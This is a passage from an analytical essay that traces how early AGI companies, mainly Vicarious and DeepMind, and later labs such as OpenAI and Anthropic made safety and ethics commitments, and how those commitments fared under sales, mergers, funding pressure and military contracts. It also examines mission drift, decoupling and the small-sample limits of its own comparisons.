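Vicarious had also probably registered as a flexible purpose corporation (FPC), an unusual type of company that California created in 2011. Trea's *D Scott Phoenix*, a list of Phoenix's patents, gives the owner of one issued on 26 April 2022 as "Vicarious FPC, Inc." The California Corporations Code's *Section 2602* (2011) required every flexible purpose corporation to include those words, or an abbreviation of them, in its name.

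Directors of an ordinary company can get into legal trouble if they sacrifice too much profit for a social goal. A flexible purpose corporation could write a "special purpose" into its articles of incorporation, its founding document. This purpose could be charitable, or it could be to reduce the company's harm to its workers, customers, society or the environment. An AGI company could have chosen to protect society from dangerous AI, and its directors could then have cited that purpose to justify delaying a profitable product. It is not known what purpose Vicarious chose, or whether it related to safety.

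Even a well-chosen purpose would have had limited force. Gibson Dunn's *California Adopts Two New Corporate Forms to Advance Social Benefits* (2011), a summary by a law firm that helped write the bill, explains the main rules:

- Directors "may consider" the special purpose and give it whatever weight they think relevant.
- Members of the public can't sue the company for neglecting it.
- A material change to the purpose needs the approval of two-thirds of every class of shares. So does a merger into a company that doesn't share the purpose.
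- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress, but a company with fewer than 100 shareholders can vote to skip this.

Directors were also protected by the ordinary rule that courts don't punish honest mistakes of business judgement, which the California Senate (2011) described in its analysis of the bill. California has since renamed the form the "social purpose corporation". Under Section 2700 of the current California Corporations Code, directors "shall" consider the relevant factors, but each director still decides which factors are relevant.

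The two-thirds rule was the strongest protection, but only shareholders could use it. Someone who owned 34% of any one class of shares could have blocked a merger into an ordinary company even if all the other owners wanted to sell. If the shareholders agreed to a sale, a worried employee or member of the public could not stop it.

California created a stricter form, the benefit corporation, on the same day. Its directors have to consider how their decisions affect society, and whether the company would serve its purpose better by staying independent than by selling itself. Shareholders can sue over a failure to pursue the public benefit, and small companies can't opt out of the annual report. This form would have better suited a company worried about what a future owner might do with its AGI.

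Still, Vicarious's choice shows some intent. Neither form existed until January 2012, so the company must have adopted its form after it started operating. If it was a California corporation at the time, two-thirds of each class of shares had to approve the change.

### Robots, and a sale to Intrinsic

Vicarious had far more money than the AGI companies of the 2000s. Its website lists over $250 million in funding and names Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among its investors. CB Insights' undated list gives $68 million, which is probably an older figure. ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* also names Samsung, Wipro and the robot maker ABB as investors. In that article, Phoenix said that products were a side effect of the research and didn't drive it. He told the World Economic Forum that most venture capitalists funded startups for only 12 months at a time, whereas Vicarious could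 plan ten years ahead.

The company first worked on vision. In 2013 it announced a program that could read captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, with at least 90% accuracy. It later turned to industrial robots, and its clients included the mailing and shipping company Pitney Bowes. On its website, the company described a route from industrial applications to AI for robots, then to general-purpose robots and finally to human-level AI, and compared this with Amazon's growth from a bookshop to an "everything store".

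Vicarious never publicly gave up on AGI, but it postponed that goal to sell other products first, much as Webmind had done with its market predictions.

Vicarious also did some research with a likely military connection. In February 2022, *Context and Priming in Recursive Cortical Networks* (George, 2022) presented the results of a project on using context to interpret images. George noted that without this ability, a stop sign drawn on the side of a building would confuse a self-driving car. The slides are in the collection of the US Defense Technical Information Center, so a defence agency probably paid for the work. The company isn't known to have promised to avoid such work.

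Alphabet's robotics software company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious in April 2022 for an undisclosed sum. Phoenix spent a year at Intrinsic as chief product and revenue officer. George became a researcher at Google DeepMind. While there, he told Faggella in *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor* that people should keep powerful AI under their control as a tool.

None of Vicarious's safety language is known to have survived the sale as a commitment. According to a notice on its website, Intrinsic has bought "the Vicarious business". The notice also mentions a "shared mission", and George's article about not getting ahead of ourselves is still on the site. Intrinsic isn't known to have adopted the industrial-safety pledge or the special purpose, but nobody is known to have renounced them either.

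It is also unclear whether shareholders voted on giving up the special purpose, which would have required a two-thirds majority. That rule covered mergers in which the flexible purpose corporation ceased to exist, and Intrinsic may have bought Vicarious in some other way. If shareholders did vote, that was the only point at which the special purpose had a real chance of affecting the outcome, and the sale went ahead.

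### The conditions of the DeepMind sale

Legg was much more worried than Phoenix. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 primer, quotes him as calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century" and "something approaching absolute power". DeepMind's official mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, with no mention of safety. But when the founders sold the company, they tried to bind the buyer to terms that reflected their concerns.

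Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson and $400 million according to the primer. Hodson writes that Hassabis had plenty of cash and a plan to fund the research by making games. Because he didn't have to sell, he could ask for more. Goertzel, whose investors kept pulling out, had never been in that position.

The founders reportedly obtained three things, and the evidence for each is different.

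The primer says that DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Mallaby's history says that Suleyman pushed Google hardest for a board, according to a LessWrong *Book review*.

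Hassabis later said that the deal ruled out using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Hodson's account of the Review Agreement doesn't mention this restriction. The two sides could have put it in the contract or another document, or just agreed to it in conversation.

Hodson writes that DeepMind was supposed to operate as a separate entity, with Google's money and computers, without losing control. Ten people told Reuters (2025) that Hassabis and his co-founders tried to protect DeepMind from corporate interference after the sale. This is good evidence of what the founders wanted, but it doesn't establish what Google had agreed to.

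The text of the agreement isn't public. DeepMind wouldn't answer Hodson's detailed questions about it, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". So everything known about the board's powers comes from one anonymous person, who thought those powers were legally solid.

### Could anyone have enforced the agreement?

If Hodson's source was right, this was the strongest safety arrangement any of these companies had. Voss's advisers had no known powers. But DeepMind's own founders were on the board, so it was more likely to stop Google's executives from taking over an AGI than to stop the founders from building a dangerous one.

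The board's authority also depended on somebody deciding that DeepMind had built AGI. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and the agreement's definition, if it had one, is unknown. If Google had a say in that decision, it could have kept control by insisting that each new system was not AGI.

It is also unclear who would have gone to court to enforce the agreement. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, so DeepMind was in a poor position to sue its owner. The founders might have been able to sue if they had signed the agreement personally, but Hodson doesn't say whether they did. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't complain if Google broke it.

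In practice the founders had other ways of putting pressure on Google. Hodson describes three:

- Many researchers were loyal to Hassabis and might have followed him to a competitor.
- DeepMind's successes, such as its victory over a world champion at Go, gave Google good publicity.
- Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic to AGI research.

All three could fade. Researchers and executives leave, and publicity, as Hodson points out, needs constant renewal.

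### A promise about patients

The first known conflict between a DeepMind promise and Google's plans concerned hospital records. In February 2016 DeepMind started a health division under Suleyman. The division's app, Streams, was meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman wrote that year that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

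In November 2018, Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind Health would join it. DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. It told Hodson that no contracts had moved to Google yet and that none would without the hospitals' consent. It added that Streams becoming a Google service didn't mean patient data could be "used to provide other Google products or services".

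Suleyman had promised to keep the data away from all Google services. The word "other" made that promise much narrower, because Streams itself was now going to be a Google service. DeepMind reworded the promise when the original would have got in the way of a reorganisation.

The hospitals had some power here, because they could refuse consent. The review panel had less, because it could only inspect and object. Mike Bracken, one of its members, resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors. DeepMind had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.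 That freedom made the panel a genuine outside check.

Google explained the change by saying that a single team would have more resources, and DeepMind repeated this explanation. This may well be true, but it would be just as true of AGI research.

### The campaign for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get a stronger legal position. In 2021 Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the negotiations and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April. According to The Verge Today, one of the founders' proposals was to give DeepMind the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) also mentions a partial spinout.

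Their repeated requests suggest that they didn't consider the 2014 agreement sufficient. They would have had less need for a new legal structure if the Ethics Board had firm control of any future AGI. They may also have wanted independence for ordinary reasons, such as freedom to choose their own research.

DeepMind's founders were negotiating from a weak position because the company was expensive to run. They could refuse Google's money before the sale, but by 2021 their laboratory depended on it. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. If it had left Alphabet that year, lost those customers and kept its costs the same, it would have needed to find about £336 million a year.

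Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one in the 2014 agreement or existed alongside it. If it replaced the original, Google had kept an ethics board but reversed its purpose, since the original was meant to limit Google's control.

### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

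OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then, but "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers took to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes in a passage quoted in the LessWrong review. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. Google said combining their talent and computing power would speed up its work and help it develop AI responsibly. Hassabis led the new unit, so he gained influence over Google's AI as a whole. But DeepMind was now responsible for Gemini, the family of models at the centre of Google's competition with OpenAI. It was no longer a separate entity in the sense Hassabis had wanted in 2014.

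The merger is hard to call a simple defeat for safety, because a founder who worries about AGI may do more good running a large company's AI than a small independent laboratory. But he would also have to meet that company's deadlines, and his "wartime" remark suggests he felt that pressure.

### The end of the weapons pledge

Google published a set of AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project. The principles included a list of uses that Google would not pursue, among them weapons, surveillance that broke international norms, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. This was a clear and public conduct pledge, but it was a company policy that Google could change at any time without asking anyone.

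In February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together, including on national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights in its new principles.

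Their argument is a reason to allow some military work. If authoritarian governments are going to use AI in their armed forces anyway, a democracy might be worse off when its best AI companies refuse to help. But Google could have allowed that work with a narrower exception, and the argument doesn't explain why the company also had to remove its promise about technologies likely to cause overall harm.

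Hassabis had once said that a ban on military use was a condition of selling his company, but his name was now on the explanation for dropping Google's own version of the ban. That December, the US Defense Department gave its staff access to Gemini. Outsiders can't tell whether Google kept the 2014 condition without seeing its text. Google might be able to say that it had kept its word if the condition covered only technology that DeepMind had before the merger, but if it covered everything that DeepMind's researchers helped to make, it was no longer in force.

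| Commitment | Best evidence for it | Who could enforce it | What happened under pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious's special purpose | The letters "FPC" in its name | Shareholders | Vicarious's owners sold it in 2022 | Unknown |
| Ethics Board control of DeepMind's AGI | An anonymous account of a contract | Possibly the founders | Google executives dominated the board reported in 2021 | Untested, perhaps reworded |
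| No military use of DeepMind's technology | Hassabis's recollection | Unknown | The US military began using Gemini | Dropped, if it covered Gemini |
| DeepMind's separate operation | Recollections of people involved | The founders, by threatening to leave | Google ended the talks, then merged DeepMind with Brain | Dropped |
| Keeping patient data away from Google services | Suleyman's written statement | Hospitals and regulators | Google took over the health division | Reworded |
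| Google's list of banned uses | Published principles | Google | Google removed it, citing global competition | Dropped |

### Hassabis steps aside

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman. He also became chief scientist of Alphabet and kept his job at its drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

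The reasons are disputed. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he had been handing over the daily work on Gemini for at least a year. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) quotes Dan Shipper, the head of an AI subscription service, who thought Google needed to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about fundamental research. Google did not attribute the change to delays in its models. None of these accounts cites a safety dispute as the cause.

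The change still matters for the promises of 2014, because much of DeepMind's bargaining power came from Hassabis personally. Staff in London wondered whether he would keep any real influence and whether Google was moving power to its headquarters in California, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Suleyman had left Google in 2022, but Legg was still there as chief AGI scientist. If the original Ethics Board still exists, its members are not known.

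### Did safety research gain from the sale?

The sale to Google arguably helped DeepMind work on safety. Google's money paid for research that the company could hardly have afforded by making computer games, and some of that research was about safety. Hodson noted in 2019 that DeepMind's programs were beginning to learn their goals from human feedback. Legg had co-written a paper on this method in 2017 with researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI, and AI companies later used versions of it to train chatbots. The method resembles the training that Goertzel once planned for Novamente.

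In 2024 Google DeepMind also published a Frontier Safety Framework. It describes levels of dangerous capability, such as serious help with cyberattacks, and says the company will test for them and take precautions when a model reaches one. Novamente and Adaptive A.I. never specified a trigger and a response in this way. But like the 2018 principles, the framework is Google's own policy, and Google can revise it.

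An independent DeepMind might have been more careful, or it might have run out of money and sold itself later on worse terms. More safety research isn't a substitute for what the founders asked for in 2014. Researchers can find that a system is dangerous, but someone with authority over the company still has to decide not to release it.

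## What predicted whether a commitment lasted

DeepMind's founders asked for the strongest terms of anyone in this history, and Google later dropped or reworded several of them. Peter Voss promised almost nothing and has held the same opinion about safety for twenty years. He would have one of the best records if lasting only meant repeating the same statement.

A commitment's wording and the duty it imposes don't always last together. SingularityNET kept its wording about community control, but in 2024 the community still hadn't received the wallets it was supposed to take over. The Singularity Institute dropped its 2001 wording about building a seed AI and resolved to write no code until the theory was ready, which was a stricter duty.

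### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Kind of claim | Who could enforce it | Source of money | Did the founder keep control? | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Conduct pledge: theory before building | Its own leaders | Mostly donations | Partly; Yudkowsky stayed, but the directors changed | Low, since it had no working design | Kept until at least 2012; hardly tested |
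| Self-Aware Systems | No known promise | Nobody | Unknown | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown |
| Novamente and OpenCog | Design claim: friendliness as a goal; also open code | Nobody, though anyone could inspect the open code | Contracts, grants and donations | Yes | Engineering time; open code brought in help | Goal reworded and untested; code published |
| SingularityNET | Conduct pledge: hand control to the community | Token holders, weakly | Its own tokens | Goertzel still leads | The Foundation's power over funds | Unfinished in 2024; control of an AGI untested |
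| Adaptive A.I. | Belief claim, plus informal advisers | Nobody known | Staff who took equity; other investors unknown | Yes | Almost nothing | Belief unchanged; advisers' fate unknown |
| Vicarious | Loose conduct pledge, plus a special purpose | Shareholders, for the purpose only | Venture capital and wealthy individuals | Until the sale in 2022 | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepMind | Conduct pledges and an outside check, as terms of sale | Possibly the founders | Google, from 2014 | Hassabis stayed in charge, under Google | Military contracts and speed against rivals | Some dropped or reworded; control of an AGI untested |

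DeepMind is the only one of the seven known to have faced a large business reason to break its commitments. Its other distinguishing features, such as a rich owner, may have caused the broken promises, or they may just be common among startups important enough for somebody to want their promises broken.

### Novamente and Adaptive A.I.

Goertzel and Voss both led their AGI firms, and both paid for research by selling other software, yet their safety statements had very different histories. So neither founder control nor the side business can explain the difference.

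Goertzel revised his claims several times between 2002 and 2012, while Voss kept to his view that more intelligence brings better morals.

The most likely reason is that the two men made different kinds of claims. Goertzel described a design, so he had to revise his statement whenever he changed his mind about the design. Voss stated a belief that no existing machine could disprove and that required nothing of anyone, so the fact that it lasted isn't evidence that he would have kept a more demanding promise.

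Goertzel published his code as promised, while Voss kept his private. Publishing OpenCog brought Goertzel extra help, and outsiders could easily check whether he had done it. Two firms are too few to tell whether the extra help or the ease of checking mattered more.

The contrast between Goertzel and Voss may be smaller than it appears, because Goertzel published far more. If Voss revised his plans in private, the published record would make him look steadier than he was.

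### Vicarious and DeepMind

Google's corporate group bought both companies, so being sold can't explain any difference between them. They have since moved closer together. According to Intrinsic's *Mission momentum*, Dileep George and a small team from Vicarious went to DeepMind when Intrinsic bought the business. OODA Loop's *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google* reported that Intrinsic moved into Google in February 2026 and was to work closely with Google DeepMind.

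DeepMind's founders seem to have prepared for their sale much more carefully than Vicarious's did. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, according to Hodson. Vicarious has no known safety terms. DeepMind remained a separate unit for more than nine years after its sale, while Vicarious's line about industrial safety left no trace after the company was sold.

The negotiated terms may therefore have helped DeepMind keep its arrangement with Google for longer. But before ChatGPT came out, Google had much less reason to end the arrangement, and it merged DeepMind with Google Brain five months after the release.

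Vicarious's promise about human-level AI may also have applied to little of its work by the time of the sale, when the company was installing industrial robots. Phoenix had once said that human-level AI could help people cure cancer and invent fusion power "in hours or days", according to Freethink. By the sale, the company was calling itself "a turnkey robotics solutions integrator", according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*.

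DeepMind's condition about military use came under more pressure in 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and in April Google agreed to a classified contract. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had tried to prevent it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. He left in June. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over Google's military work, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

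Turner argues that the deal broke the 2014 sale condition and appears to break a 2018 pledge by DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He was a committed opponent of the contract, and outsiders can't read it. Permission to use Gemini in a weapon also doesn't prove that anyone has done so. But if Google gave up its power to restrict how the military uses its models, as Turner says, it can't keep them out of lethal autonomous weapons.

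Turner's account also bears on who could enforce DeepMind's terms. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements that were "trustless", but later focused on building trust and having a say in decisions. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave, and guesses, perhaps wrongly, that he never made the threat. A promise that relies on insiders to enforce it depends on their willingness to use their power, and outsiders may never learn whether they tried.

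### Founders, money and cost

Keeping a founder in charge was not enough to make a commitment last. Hassabis stayed in charge of DeepMind for twelve years after selling it, yet he put his name to the explanation for removing Google's weapons ban. Founders apparently kept control of Self-Aware Systems, Novamente, SingularityNET and Adaptive A.I., and none of these companies is known to have broken a promise that was expensive to keep, but none is known to have faced much temptation to break one.

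The effect of funding is hard to test because nearly every organisation had a different kind, so it can't be separated from the other differences between them. The DeepMind sale suggests that investors and founders can want different things. Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return, according to Hodson, so they had a strong reason to accept Google's offer with or without an ethics board.

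How much an organization had to give up to keep a commitment fits the outcomes best. The Institute, Goertzel and Voss gave up little by keeping theirs, whereas Google would have had to give up military work and some speed in competing with OpenAI. But this pattern depends on DeepMind, the only clear case in which keeping a commitment required a large sacrifice. The reasoning is also partly circular, because an effort to get out of a commitment is itself a good sign that keeping it required a large sacrifice.

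### A sale that left an independent board in charge of the mission

None of the seven cases gave a clear legal power to an outsider willing to use it, but Unilever's purchase of the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000 did. Unilever agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) explains that these directors could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

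For about twenty years, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, the board's chair decided to announce, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

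Fried and Reiter conclude that independent guardians can do too much as well as too little, and can harm their own mission. They know of only three companies with such guardians (the other two are OpenAI and Anthropic), so their sample is even smaller than seven. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes.

The Ben & Jerry's terms lasted much longer than DeepMind's separate operation, and they gave the directors a basis for suing Unilever, the owner. The terms failed when the directors and Unilever fought openly, because Unilever still ran the business and could get around them. An ethics board with legal control of DeepMind's AGI might have had the same problem if Google controlled the staff and computers needed to run the AGI.

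### Mission drift

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual movement away from its social purpose, usually towards whatever pays. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a version that they called "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how it works in a company with many shareholders:

1. The company avoids something profitable but harmful.
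2. A bidder who plans to start doing it offers to buy everyone's shares at a higher price.
3. Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that their own decision could affect the outcome.
4. One small shareholder hardly ever affects the outcome, so even people who dislike the harm sell.
5. Managers who want to keep control see this coming and start doing the harmful thing themselves.

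Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the choice were theirs alone. If they have a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, they count the harm as $500 (0.01 × $50,000) and sell, but at 10% they count it as $5,000 and refuse.

A startup with only a few owners should therefore resist this kind of drift better, but the Harvard chapter argues that AI startups are vulnerable to "superstakeholders", indispensable employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits.

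Its main example is OpenAI. When the company's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left.

The chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative, and many employees may just have trusted Altman. But the episode shows that staff loyalty can work against a safety commitment as well as for it. The risk that staff would leave gave Hassabis influence over Google, but OpenAI's employees used the same threat against a board whose job was to put the mission first.

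Older firms such as Vicarious gradually shifted toward work their customers would pay for and put less effort into pursuing AGI. A firm that is no longer close to building AGI can leave its safety promise unchanged for years.

### When policy and practice separate

Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean the separation of an organisation's stated policy from what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described organisations that display a formal structure to outsiders while doing their work separately. Unlike mission drift, decoupling doesn't require change over time, because the policy and the work may never have matched.

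OpenCog's aim of building safety tools might be an example of decoupling. DeepMind Health's review panel would be another if Mike Bracken's criticism of it was fair. But in both cases it is hard to tell decoupling from a sincere plan that went badly.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) looked for a related pattern in AI companies' safety frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's. Zhu followed individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less prominent, such as a separate document.

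Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Where companies published an account, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the changes, and for 30% they didn't mention the type of commitment involved. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

In one version of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates". In the announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

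If the people writing these accounts were just overlooking details, they should have overlooked both kinds of change about equally. Zhu thinks the imbalance fits decoupling better, but doesn't claim that anyone hid changes on purpose. Language models did much of the coding, and no person independent of Zhu checked it. The study compares policies with what companies said about them, so it can't establish whether employees followed the policies.

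### How little seven cases prove

A generous scoring of the seven cases would count three commitments as lasting: the Institute's resolution to put theory first, OpenCog's open code and SingularityNET's promise of community control. The other four would count as having failed or disappeared from view.

There are 35 ways to choose three organisations out of seven. A yes-or-no factor that applies to exactly three of them will therefore match this result by chance once in 35 times, or about 3%. That sounds like good evidence, but anyone looking for a predictor will try several. The kind of claim, who could enforce it, the source of money, founder control, cost and whether the firm was sold make six. If they are independent and each applies to three organisations, the chance that at least one matches is:

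1 − (34/35)⁶ ≈ 16%

Accepting near misses makes chance matches much more likely. A factor that picks out two of the three lasting commitments and one of the others would still look persuasive in an essay. A random factor does at least that well 13 times in 35, and the chance that at least one of six random factors does is about 94%.

At least two factors match the generous scoring perfectly. A nonprofit or foundation was involved in all three lasting cases and, as far as is known, in none of the other four. Goertzel also held a senior post in all three. The seven cases support both explanations equally well, although the nonprofit one seems more plausible.

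That overlap is also a reason not to treat the cases as independent. If the three organisations where Goertzel worked count as one, only five cases remain, and the commitment lasted in one of them. A factor found in only one case would then have a one-in-five chance of matching the lasting commitment by coincidence. With six such factors, the chance of at least one match would be 74%.

Legg and Thiel also connect several of the cases. Baum counted 45 active projects in 2017, and these seven are easier to study mainly because their founders wrote a lot or sold their companies to famous buyers.

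### OpenAI's tax filings

Later laboratories left better records. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission to the US tax authorities every year. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reprinted the wording from nine filings. These contain six versions of the statement, so OpenAI changed it five times, not the six times given in the title.

| Filing for | Main change |
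|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | The promise to share plans disappears |
| 2020 | Minor rewording |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI will build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | OpenAI will "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety |

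The safety wording in OpenAI's filings grew stronger before it disappeared. Someone who read the filings up to 2023 would have thought the company was becoming more committed to safety, which is a reason not to read too much into a few years of stronger safety language from a founder.

The final version also dropped the statement that a need to make money would not constrain OpenAI. In late 2024, investors had provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the funding into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business and removed the cap on their profits. Losing the cap may have mattered less than it seems. Weiss (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, finds that profit caps are often ineffective or easy to avoid.

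OpenAI kept some safety obligations after removing the word "safely" from its mission statement. Ebrahim's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* lists conditions from OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. One gives a safety committee of the nonprofit's board powers that could include halting a release. Another requires the board of the business to consider only the mission, not money, when deciding safety and security questions.

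This agreement is much stronger than DeepMind's secret contract because a public official made it with OpenAI. But Ebrahim, who noticed the missing word, thinks it will be hard to hold the boards to a safety duty that the mission no longer mentions. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would mostly be overseeing themselves.

### Did later companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the White House obtained in 2023. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only when the company's own publications through 2024 contained enough evidence. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

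The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This may be because good security is expensive and companies neglect costly promises. It may also be because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence as zero. A high score is also hard to interpret, since a company may have promised something it was going to do anyway.

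Pledges to pause development are a better test, because a company that pauses may lose its lead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Zhu's count is consistent with the index's finding, but it draws on many of the same documents.

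In July 2024, the commentators Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). The companies say they changed their commitments because of competition, and some of their revised pledges depend on what rivals do.

That explanation has some theoretical support. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* models a socially minded AGI developer under favourable assumptions and finds that the developer still couldn't minimise the harm from its competitors' unrestricted products. If so, a company that pauses alone gives up its lead and may not make the world much safer.

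Anthropic's record only partly fits the idea that cost predicted whether a commitment lasted. The company weakened its pause pledge, but it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It lost the contract as a result, and Turner writes that the government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which hurt its business. Anthropic kept one expensive commitment and loosened another, so its legal form and founders can't by themselves explain the difference. One possible reason is that Anthropic could lose a contract and continue building AI, whereas pausing would have meant stopping while its rivals continued.

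Even the commitment Anthropic kept was hard to verify. The Future of Life Institute reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.
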